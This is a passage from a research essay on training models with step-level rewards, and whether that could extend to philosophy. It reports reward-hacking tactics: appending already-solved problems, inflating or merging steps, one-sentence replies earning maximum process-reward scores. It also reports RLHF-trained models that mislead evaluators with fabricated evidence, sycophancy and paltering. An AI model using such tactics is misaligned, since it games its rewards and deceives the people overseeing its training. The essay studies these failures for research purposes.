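The most damaging exploit was to append a problem that the model could already solve. In one example, the model had to work out how many minutes a walk takes. It answered 2.5 instead of 204, then added a problem about multiplying a matrix by −1/2 and solved it correctly. The process reward model (PRM) gave the whole response a perfect reward of 1.0. Within 50 to 100 updates, training rewards reached their maximum, and accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. The researchers stopped this by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

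Models also inflated the number of steps. One version of the reward was:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × (final verdict)

Splitting easy work into smaller pieces raises the first term. If one step in ten is wrong, 90% of the steps are correct, but splitting each correct step in two raises that to about 95%. For one problem about number bases, the model wrote 19 steps early in training and 39 later, and reached the same answer both times. The version that reinforced selected steps also produced inflated step counts unless the researchers penalized extra steps, partly because the PRM missed more errors in long solutions.

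Finally, when another reward divided the credit for each step by the total number of steps, the model merged its entire solution into one step, which scored 1 out of 1 if the PRM approved it. Preventing this again required a penalty tied to the number of steps.

A careful reader could have spotted some of these failures without an answer key, since a matrix is irrelevant to a problem about a walk. But the training reward did not reveal them. Accuracy fell on problems with known answers, which showed how serious the damage was. Testing against known answers also showed which repairs worked.

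The repairs would be hard to copy in philosophy. A mathematical solution can reasonably stop at its answer, while a philosophical essay may need to qualify its conclusion after stating it. Inflation would also be harder to detect. An author could surround the disputed principle about blame with truisms, such as "people often blame one another" and "some crashes are accidents", and raise the share of acceptable steps without improving the argument. An author could also merge steps simply by writing a longer sentence. Penalizing the number of steps would require an estimate of how many the argument should have, which depends on how the labeler divides it.

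### What a majority of fifteen is worth

Suppose a judge gives 15 independent verdicts on a step, each with probability p of being right. The majority is right if at least eight of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ from k = 8 to 15 of C(15, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose which k verdicts are right. If p is 0.7, the majority is right 95% of the time. If p is 0.4, it is right only 21% of the time, so the vote is worse than a single verdict.

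The calculation assumes that p is the same for every step, but a model judges some steps well and repeatedly makes the same mistake on others. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the steps and 10% of the time on the rest. A single verdict is still right 70% of the time, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. But a majority vote is right on only 75% of the steps, because voting removes the occasional mistakes on the first group and makes mistakes on the second nearly certain.

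| How the judge behaves | One verdict is right | A majority of 15 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% accurate on every step | 70% | 95% |
| 40% accurate on every step | 40% | 21% |
| 90% accurate on three quarters of steps, 10% on the rest | 70% | 75% |
| Gives the same verdict every time, right on 70% of steps | 70% | 70% |

A judge that misses the shift between the two senses of "could" in the free-will argument would make shared errors of this kind. It will probably miss the shift in most of 15 readings, so the majority will approve the inference. Polling several models helps only if their mistakes differ. The seven models all recommended taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so their vote would have been unanimous whether or not they were right.

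A judge's accuracy can't be determined from its votes alone. A judge that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 40% of the time both split nine to six on average, and their voting records look alike. Yet the first judge's majority is right 79% of the time and the second's only 21%. Rising agreement during training isn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a model trained on its own majority answers came to agree with itself much faster than one trained on correct answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

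In mathematics, the expert labels in ProcessBench can show whether voting over a judge's verdicts helps. Voting raised the PRM's score from 63.9 to 67.5, so the judge must have been right more often than wrong on many of the steps where its verdicts varied. Without expert labels, the researchers would have known only how often the judge's verdicts on the same step matched.

### When wrong labels cancel out

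Labels can often be wrong and still be useful for training. At the start of one run in *Checking the Checkers*, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, but the majority answer, which is used as the label, is 12. A solution that ends in 9 correctly gets no reward, even though the label is wrong. Only solutions that end in 12 or 15 get the wrong reward.

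This protection depends on there being many possible wrong answers. In Newcomb's problem, if "take both" were correct and the majority said "take one", every solution that gave either answer would get the wrong reward. A step label also has only two values, so if the majority is wrong about a step, the step gets the wrong label.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found another reason why majority answers work in mathematics. Each training update combines the changes computed from many problems. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on how they add up across a batch. Together, 100 errors of equal size have only about 10 times the effect of a single error if they push the model in unrelated directions, but 100 times the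 effect if they all push it in the same direction.

To test this, the researchers corrupted the rewards on a set of mathematics solutions and measured the cosine of the angle between the resulting update and the one from correct rewards. The cosine is 1 if the updates point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. When 20% of the rewards were flipped at random, the estimate was 1.01, which is within sampling error of 1. When the researchers instead flipped 20% by rejecting the longest correct responses and accepting the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine fell to 0.29. Flipping 31% this way gave a cosine of −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. The errors in majority answers behaved like random ones, with a cosine of 0.997.

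Even with errors this harmless, training on correct answers helped more than training on majority answers. After 20 updates on majority answers, the model's majority answer was correct on 77.2% of a set of competition problems, up from 74.7%, compared with 84.5% after 20 updates on correct answers.

Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to do worst where the same misconception affects many problems, and philosophy may well be such a case. A judge that misses the shift in "could" will probably miss it in many essays about free will. One that favors one-boxing may reject the dominance principle wherever it appears, and a preference for confident prose would affect essays on every subject. These errors would resemble the flips made by rule, and a larger batch would not remove them. Finding out how widely a judge's philosophical errors are shared would require correct labels.

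### Where the judges learned mathematics

The models that labeled steps in these experiments may have depended on answer keys for their own mathematical skill. He et al. list the Qwen3 series among the models that reached their level of performance through large-scale reinforcement learning with rewards checked against ground truth. Rahman et al. used a judge from that series. It labeled steps without seeing the answers to the problems it was judging, but its developers had used answers to other problems to improve its reasoning.

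uPRM is a less clear case. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* states that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was trained without step labels, but this leaves open how much of that training used checked final answers. The method therefore uses no step labels at any stage, but its success doesn't show that a model could judge mathematics well without ever having learned from correct answers.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that earlier training matters. The researchers trained models on very few problems, on partly false answers, or on rewards derived from the models' own outputs. Qwen models with extensive earlier training in mathematics and science improved in those subjects under all three conditions. Llama models did not, and neither did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in ordinary training data. After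 the researchers trained a Llama model on more mathematical text and fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning, it also improved under all three conditions.

Language models are also trained on a great deal of philosophy, so their verdicts on philosophical steps are unlikely to be random. But while mathematicians mostly agree about which steps are correct, philosophers defend both sides of the disputes that a labeler most needs to settle. Training on more philosophy would teach a model more of the arguments about the dominance principle, but not whether the principle is correct.

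*SPARK* suggests that its method could extend to ethical reasoning, but acknowledges that all its experiments were in mathematics. The researchers chose mathematics because ProcessBench and correct answers let them check the labels and the trained models, and they note that subjective fields lack both. A similar check in philosophy would have to compare the judge's verdicts with those of human experts, who may disagree with one another or share the judge's mistakes.

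## Labeling by human experts: agreement, disagreement and cost

How much experts disagree about philosophy depends partly on what they are rating. Two philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, may still agree that a particular objection to it is weak. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of conceptual arguments around this possibility. It pairs written positions with critiques, and experts scored all 951 critiques by hand. The scores are detailed evidence about whether experts can judge philosophical reasoning consistently, though they are not step labels.

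### Rating objections instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues argue that an argument is easier to rate than a conclusion, especially when the rater can see what the argument is replying to. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, and Bob objects that it conflicts with our intuitions about trolley cases or that it fails when the amount of welfare is infinite. Both objections are reasonable if Alice hasn't addressed them, but the infinity objection is almost irrelevant if she has limited her claim to finite cases. The trolley objection is more central to her view but will always depend on intuition. A rater can notice all this without deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

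The 442 positions cover subjects such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and AI safety. Models wrote about half of the critiques. The researchers mostly kept model-written critiques on which their best model judges disagreed, so the dataset is harder for models than a random sample would be.

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
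| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can work out what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
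| Overall | How good the critique is, starting from centrality × strength |

The product of centrality and strength measures how far the critique refutes the position. If the product is 0.25, a reader who was fully convinced by the position should lose a quarter of her confidence in it. Appeals to authority have no strength, so a critique of mind–body dualism has a strength of 0 if its only point is that most philosophers reject dualism. The same fact would be decisive if the answer key came from a survey of philosophers.

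Raters first score each critique without seeing who wrote it or what anyone else thought of it. If two raters differ widely, they discuss the critique, and a rater who has overlooked something can add a revised score, though the dataset keeps the original. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and the next most active rater scored 211, so for at least 444 critiques the expert label is one person's rating.

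### How closely the raters agreed

To compare two sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues use a weighted average of the differences between them:

loss = 0.5 × |difference in overall| + 0.2 × |difference in centrality × strength| + 0.1 × |difference in clarity| + 0.1 × |difference in correctness| + 0.05 × |difference in dead weight| + 0.05 × |difference in single issue|

The weights add up to 1, so a loss of 0.14 means that the ratings differ by 0.14 on average. If Cooper rated a critique's clarity below 0.5, only the clarity and overall scores count, since she could hardly judge the strength of one she didn't understand.

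The argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is", illustrates the loss. The objection in one critique, that the first premise already contains an "ought", is mistaken because that premise only reports a belief. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

| Rater | Strength | Correctness | Overall | Loss against Cooper |
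|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Oesterheld | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Nguyen | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The same three experts gave scores of 1, 0.95 and 1 to the critique that the second premise contains the moral claim, so they agreed about which objection works. A judge that approved the wrong objection would have located the error in the wrong premise.

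Most critiques produced less agreement than these two. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, his ratings had a loss of 0.139 against her first ratings, while GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, had a loss of 0.208. Two other raters had losses of 0.159 and 0.151, compared with 0.204 and 0.211 respectively for GPT-5. The experts were closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, but a typical difference of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 is substantial.

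The researchers then tested whether discussion could reduce these differences. Four experts independently rated 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, where they were told to change a rating only for a reason, not just because others disagreed. The raters' average losses against the final group average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterward. GPT-5's loss was 0.169.

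Some of this improvement came from taking more care. Cooper double-checked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, which reduced her loss from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best model judges while checking, but she thought they added little.

Three large disagreements remained:

- In one case, the raters interpreted the text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.
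- Another concerned an argument that poverty doesn't reduce freedom, because only interference by other people can. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and claims that it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. One rater gave it 0.35 overall and the others between 0.70 and 0.78, depending on how convincing they found the comparison.
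- The last concerned a proposal to relocate households to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions. The critique replies that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters disagreed about whether this was a real objection or something that anyone making the proposal must already have considered, and their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

A formal checker also could not label interpretations and appeals to intuition. Experts can judge many of these steps, but they can't always resolve their disagreements by discussion.

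### What agreement among these experts is worth

The raters disagreed about one critique's conclusion but largely agreed on the critique's strength. This is the best evidence that the ratings measure more than shared opinions, because it is what we would expect if people can judge an argument separately from the view it supports. Cooper and colleagues reasonably conclude that rating arguments reduces subjectivity without removing it.

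However, the four main raters work together at Redwood Research and wrote the paper that introduced the rubric. They probably share assumptions about which considerations matter, especially in decision theory and AI safety, where they have published. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. A stronger test would be to give the same critiques and rubric to philosophers from several traditions who had never discussed them with the original group. If their losses against Cooper were also around 0.14, it would be harder to attribute the agreement to a shared background.

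Even that result would not make the ratings ground truth. If every rater missed the same reply to an objection, they would agree on the wrong score. For claims about what is intuitive, the rubric also defines correctness partly by opinion, because raters combine their own intuition with a guess about what the average person would think. An appeal to intuition can therefore get a high correctness score because people accept it, and acceptance is the weakest of the three things a step label can mean.

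Agreement depends heavily on the raters and the task, as other collections of rated arguments show. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) examined the Dagstuhl corpus, in which three experts rated the quality of the same arguments. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ_b, which is 1 if two raters rank the arguments identically and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.428 to 0.545. If there were no ties, two experts would put 71% to 77% of argument pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. A 31-billion-parameter model used as a judge scored between 0.45 and 0.47 with each expert.

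The model therefore matched the experts about as well as they matched one another, but human-level agreement is a low standard when the experts differ so often. The Dagstuhl figures use a different measure from the loss above, so they can't be used to tell which group of experts agreed more. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tested the judge on pairs of arguments that crowd workers had scored. When the judge chose the same argument in both orders of presentation, it matched the crowd 95% of the time on pairs where the crowd had a strong preference, but only 57% where the crowd was nearly indifferent.

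Models don't always agree with experts as closely as people do, though. *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026) reports that students agreed with an expert's ratings of a set of counterarguments more closely than models did. Chance-corrected agreement with the expert was 0.33 for most of the models and 0.17 for a LLaMA model.

Some datasets have no measure of human agreement to compare a model against. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested 12 models on a corpus of 13,952 comparisons between arguments. The best reached a Cohen's κ of 0.493, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But only one crowd worker had judged each pair, so nobody knows how well a second person would have agreed with the first, or whether the model's score is poor or close to the best possible.

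The identity of the raters is often unclear too. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) surveyed such datasets and found that they include too little information about their annotators, who come from a narrow range of social backgrounds. It also examined 24 datasets that keep each annotator's labels separate. Separate labels would be useful in philosophy, because an average hides the difference between doubt and disagreement. An average score of 0.5 for the free-will argument's principle about blame could mean that every expert is unsure about it, or that half are certain it is true and half are certain it is false. A PRM trained on the average would learn the same number in both cases.

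### How well models reproduce the expert ratings

Cooper and colleagues also measured whether a model could tell which of two critiques of the same position was better. If the model ranks them in the wrong order, the loss is the difference between their expert scores, so reversing critiques scored 0.9 and 0.1 gives a loss of 0.8, while reversing critiques scored 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of 0.02. The average loss was 0.080 for GPT-5, 0.099 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.173 for random ratings. Newer and larger models usually did better, which eased a worry that training models to please users or to be cautious might have made them worse critics.

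"Thinking" modes, in which a model reasons at length before answering, barely helped. The researchers compared ten pairs of models with and without extended thinking. Thinking improved the score in six pairs, worsened it in three and made no difference in one. No change was larger than 0.015, which is within the margin of error. The researchers suspect that models learn this kind of reasoning mainly from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions such as those in philosophy.

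Those models were from 2025, and the difference may have grown since then. In a small test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.050 when it reasoned before rating and 0.065 when it didn't.

By August 2026, the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings under the name LMCA. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings contain noise, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. The best models were still well below this in August, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would approach it in about a year. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on their broader index of conceptual reasoning, with 73.6 out of an estimated maximum of 91. LMCA makes up 60% of that index, and the rest comes from tests of consistency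 and decision theory.

A high LMCA score means that a model rates arguments as these experts do, so a model that correctly gave an argument a lower rating for a flaw they had all missed would lose points.

A judge could also score fairly well by recognizing a critique's style instead of assessing its quality. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong.

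### What 800,000 expert labels would cost

Cooper and colleagues report that rating a short critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes. If an expert in philosophy needed 10 minutes for each step label, a set as large as PRM800K would take:

800,000 × 10 minutes = 8,000,000 minutes ≈ 133,000 hours

At 1,800 working hours a year, that is a year of full-time work for 74 people. The range of 5 to 15 minutes gives 67,000 to 200,000 hours. Some steps would take much less time than a critique, but a disputed premise could easily take more.

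These figures cover only one opinion per step. In the 52-critique test, four people spending seven and a half hours each in meetings would add about 35 minutes of expert time per critique. Four ratings at 10 minutes each would bring the total to 75 minutes. At that rate, labeling 800,000 steps would take a million hours.

Finding enough experts might be harder than paying them. At $100 an hour, 133,000 hours of labeling would cost about $13 million, which a large AI company could afford. But even if all 1,785 philosophers who completed the 2020 PhilPapers Survey took part, each would have to spend about 75 hours labeling steps, and many would be working outside their specialties.

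So developers usually collect a small set of expert ratings to train or test a model judge, which can then label any number of steps. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* shows that this may require little expert data. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B to predict the expert score for a critique as a single digit from 0 to 9. Because experts are uncertain about their own ratings, the researchers used a bell curve centered on the expert's score as the training target, which penalized near misses less than large errors. In one experiment, training on 262 critiques reduced the model's ranking error on new critiques from 0.111 to 0.053. At 10 minutes each, those ratings take about 44 hours.

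The improvement came mostly from rejecting bad critiques. Before training, the model gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had scored 0.1 or lower, compared with 10% of equally bad human-written ones. Fluent or confident prose may have misled it, although the way the researchers selected critiques for the dataset could also explain part of the difference. After training, the model scored none of these bad critiques that high. It kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had learned more than the original wording, but it may have relied on other superficial features that rewording can preserve.

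Expert ratings can also be used only for testing. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used LMCA as one check for side effects after training models to avoid risk. For step labels, a developer would need some expert ratings to train the judge and others, on different arguments, to test it. Mistakes the experts share would affect both sets, so the test would not reveal them.

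### From rating a critique to labeling a step

Training a PRM requires a score for each step, but the experts rated objections to a whole position. A simple conversion would match each critique to the step it attacks and label that step 1 minus the strength of its strongest critique. In the Aunt Dahlia argument, the successful critique attacks the claim that both premises are descriptive and has a strength of 1, so that claim would get a 0. The failed critique attacks the same claim, but its low strength wouldn't raise the label, which depends only on the strongest critique.

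This rule would give a perfect label to any step that nobody had criticized. The original dataset has only about two critiques per position, so most steps in a long argument would pass by default. Someone would have to look for objections to every step and mark a step as untested if nobody had seriously tried to find one.

The overall score would also be wrong for labeling steps, because it depends on how much the step matters. In one of the rubric's examples, a position gives X and Y independent 50% chances of being true and infers a 75% chance that at least one is true. An attack on X alone has a centrality of about one third, so even a complete refutation of X scores only about one third when strength is multiplied by centrality. But if X is false, the step that asserts it should get a 0. Strength is closer to what a step label needs, but it is often unclear which claim a critique attacks,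 and therefore whether its strength or its centrality is low. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues didn't try to settle disagreements about strength alone. Naming the step before anyone rates the objection should remove most of this uncertainty.

The treatment of ambiguity would also have to change. When a position has several plausible readings, raters give most weight to the one under which the critique does worst. This is a sensible way to stop critiques from attacking a straw man, but it could hide the fault in the free-will argument. The principle about blame and the claim about determinism are each most plausible under a different sense of "could". If raters judged each step under its best reading, both might pass, even though the argument needs the same sense of "could" in both. Raters should choose that sense before labeling any steps.

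A harder problem is that a premise is itself a conclusion. Asking experts whether the principle about blame is correct requires the kind of judgment that Cooper and colleagues consider harder than rating an argument. One solution is to separate the premise from the support it gives. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes a prototype called Pensatura that records each argument's premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion. That claim can have its own grounds and objections, so it could also have its own label.

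Ocampo and colleagues describe criteria for logical quality that make a similar distinction. Raters consider whether the premises are worth accepting, whether they are relevant to the conclusion, and whether together they are sufficient to justify it. In the free-will argument, experts who read "could" the same way should mostly agree about relevance and sufficiency but not about whether to accept the principle. The principle's label should therefore record who accepted it and why, instead of an average rating.

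How closely experts would agree on such labels is unknown, because judging a specific objection is easier than finding the fault in a step without one. A study modeled on the 52-critique test could measure their agreement with a modest amount of expert time. If four experts independently labeled six steps in each of 52 arguments, at five minutes per label, they would need 104 hours in total before any discussion.

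## What a model learns when it is trained on judged steps

A step label from a person or a model judge records that the evaluator accepted the step. Whether she accepts it depends partly on its soundness, meaning here that the step is true or follows from what came before. It also depends on how fluent the step is, how confident it sounds and whether she already agreed with it. We can therefore write:

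label = soundness + everything else that wins approval

A model trained on such labels learns to raise the sum. How much of the increase comes from greater soundness depends on how much each part of the sum varies among the steps the model writes.

### Choosing the best of sixteen steps

A simple way to train on judged steps is to have a model write 16 versions of a step, keep the one with the highest label and train the model to write more like it. Suppose the two parts of the label are independent and each follows a normal distribution. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen version gains:

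in soundness: 1.766 × V_s / √(V_s + V_a)

in other approval: 1.766 × V_a / √(V_s + V_a)

Here V_s is the variance of soundness, and V_a is the variance of everything else that wins approval. The gains below are in standard deviations of soundness.

| V_s | V_a | Gain in soundness | Gain in other approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

In the last row, the chosen step is still sounder than average, but 80% of the rise in its label comes from something other than soundness. A developer who looks only at the labels sees a large improvement and can't tell what it consists of.

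The two parts may also be negatively correlated. A careful qualification, for example, often makes a philosophical step sounder but less impressive. If soundness has a variance of 1 and the other part has a variance of 4, choosing the step with the highest label does not improve soundness when their correlation is −0.5. At −0.7, the chosen step is about 0.48 standard deviations less sound than average.

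A single round of selection chooses only among steps the model already writes, but repeated training changes what it writes and may lead it to a style new to the evaluator. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarizes a classification of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The table illustrates the "regressional" variant, in which selecting for high scores also selects for whatever else raises them. The "extremal" variant is worse, because the usual relation between score and quality may no longer hold at very high scores.

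### Step scores in mathematics

In mathematics, researchers can measure accuracy independently of the reward, so they can see how far the two diverge. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on PRM scores for AIME problems. One of the PRMs they used, which Zhang and colleagues had built by consensus filtering, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. Within 100 updates, the model was earning the maximum reward from this PRM and solving none of the problems. It had learned to reply with a single sentence saying that it would work through the problem step by step. The reward was the lowest score of any step, so one sentence without an error could earn the maximum.

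A second PRM, from Skywork, estimates the chance of success instead of locating the first error. The model trained on its scores learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded 4%.

To measure how much style contributed to the gain in reward, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, but the reworded solutions averaged 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest may not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy had hardly changed.

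Before training, style had seemed to have almost no effect on either type of PRM. Rewording ordinary solutions usually changed their scores by less than 0.1. Testing a labeler on ordinary text can therefore miss a weakness that training will expose.

This was a difficult test for the PRMs because a model this small solves almost no AIME problems. Its attempts hardly differ in correctness, so the rewards have to reflect other differences. In the selection example, V_s would be close to zero. The PRMs in *SPARK* improved models that could already solve many of their training problems, although those models also found ways to exploit the rewards. When all of a model's arguments on a hard philosophy question share the same flaw, a judge may face the same difficulty as the PRMs did with the small model.

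### A model that judged its own moral arguments

In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment testing whether rewarding a model for good moral arguments would also improve its moral judgment.

They first had a large model extract 185 candidate dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and write each one as a premise P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A logic solver then tested whether P was compatible with each duty separately but not with both together. It confirmed that 156 of the dilemmas were real conflicts, at least as the model had formalized them. The solver could not determine which duty should give way, because the formulas treat both as absolute. For example, when keeping a promise conflicts with preventing serious harm, the formulas can't express that the harm matters more.

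The researchers then trained a Gemma model with about 4 billion parameters. They asked it to argue each dilemma from five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, which made 780 prompts. For each prompt, it wrote eight arguments and compared all 28 pairs for quality, in both orders of presentation. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. A statistical model converted these results into a strength s for each argument, and the reward was:

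r = s − λ × (length − average length) / standard deviation of length

The second term, weighted by a fixed λ, penalizes arguments that are longer than the others in their group. Training made an argument more likely if its reward was above the average of the other seven and less likely if it was below. The judge was the same model that was learning to argue, so it also changed during training, and no reward depended on whether a verdict was right.

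The model learned a style of speaking. It used "must" and "should" much more often, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. Of all the stylistic features the researchers measured, the reward favored "must" and "should" most strongly. Nearly the same change appeared under all five theories, so the model had not simply adopted one theory's vocabulary.

Three existing tests then measured its moral judgment. MoralChoice presents dilemmas with two options, ELEPHANT uses everyday requests for advice, and MORABLES requires the model to identify the moral of a fable.

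| What the test measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places (ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Reply is hedged or indirect (ELEPHANT) | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party is narrating (ELEPHANT) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem (ELEPHANT) | 5.2% | 7.5% |
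| Model picks the correct moral (MORABLES) | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but its judgment did not improve. Moral sycophancy, the researchers' term for siding with the narrator, stayed about the same. Accuracy on the fables, the only one of these tests with a fixed right answer, fell by 3.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8). The model scored the replies for framing itself, but a larger model not involved in the training found a bigger increase, of 4.3 points.

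De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to use the easiest premise available, which is the one in the user's question. An experiment without training fits this explanation. When they put four selected examples of decisive answers in the original model's prompt, its verdicts changed with the order of the options only 2.1% of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. The gain in consistency also did not extend to comparisons of arguments written by people, where the trained model's preference reversed with the order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

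The evidence comes from one small model, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. Two variants, one using invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, also made its verdicts steadier without improving its judgment. But the researchers didn't test a separate, fixed judge, so the results may be partly due to the model judging itself, and they didn't have people rate the trained model's arguments. The rewards also applied to whole arguments, so *Consistency Is Not Validity* provides direct evidence about grading essays but only indirect evidence about step labels. A judge that had to grade the user's premise as a separate step might have flagged it.

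### When the evaluators are people

People can be misled in similar ways. The best-known evidence concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a model on the output of a reward model that predicts human ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Training with a general reward model raised the share of answers they approved by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed accuracy. They accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers, up from 46.7% before the training.

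A reward model built for the task gave a similar result: evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. On programming problems, where evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code, the rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models produced more believable fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

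Later work has cast doubt on how general these results are. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward model in the story task never saw the story. The model being trained saw only a short extract, which in 86% to 88% of cases contained too little information to determine the answer. When the researchers supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model's accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling, so the original decline was not robust to the change of model. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations.

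The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence about evaluators who have what they need to check an answer. It may be a better guide to philosophy, where evaluators often lack that information. Chandna and colleagues could fix the reward by restoring the story, but no missing text would settle a philosophical question such as whether people are to blame only for what they could have avoided.

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

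Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' factual claims less accurate.

El and Zou (2025) found the same combination in *Moloch's Bargain* when they trained models to win over simulated customers and voters. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but it also increased empty rhetoric and paltering, which means misleading people with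 true statements. These studies rewarded sales, votes or satisfaction, so they can't show how much a careful philosophical labeler would be misled. But paltering is a particular concern for step labels, because each true statement could earn a good label.

Replacing people with stronger model judges does not clearly help. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a strong model to train smaller judges, then trained other models on the judges' scores. Among judges that scored without reasoning first, larger ones delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Rubrics written by the strong model did not prevent it either. The strong model also gave high ratings to models trained with judges that reasoned first, but one of those models had learned to deceive both judges. It also did very well on a public benchmark that used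 a different judge. Approval from a second judge, even a better one, is therefore limited evidence that the first was measuring quality.

### Judged steps compared with a verdict on the whole

Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed process supervision to keep models from exploiting measurable results. But an evaluator's acceptance of a step is also a measurable result. On this view, training on judged steps brings back the original problem, because the model can exploit the evaluator's verdict on each step instead of a single verdict on the outcome.

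The main reply is that verdicts on single steps can be more accurate than verdicts on whole arguments. A labeler deciding whether one inference follows has less to overlook than someone grading an essay, and experts often agreed about a specific objection even when they disagreed about the conclusion. If judging steps separately reduced V_a from 4 to 1, the gain in soundness in the selection example would rise from 0.79 to 1.25.

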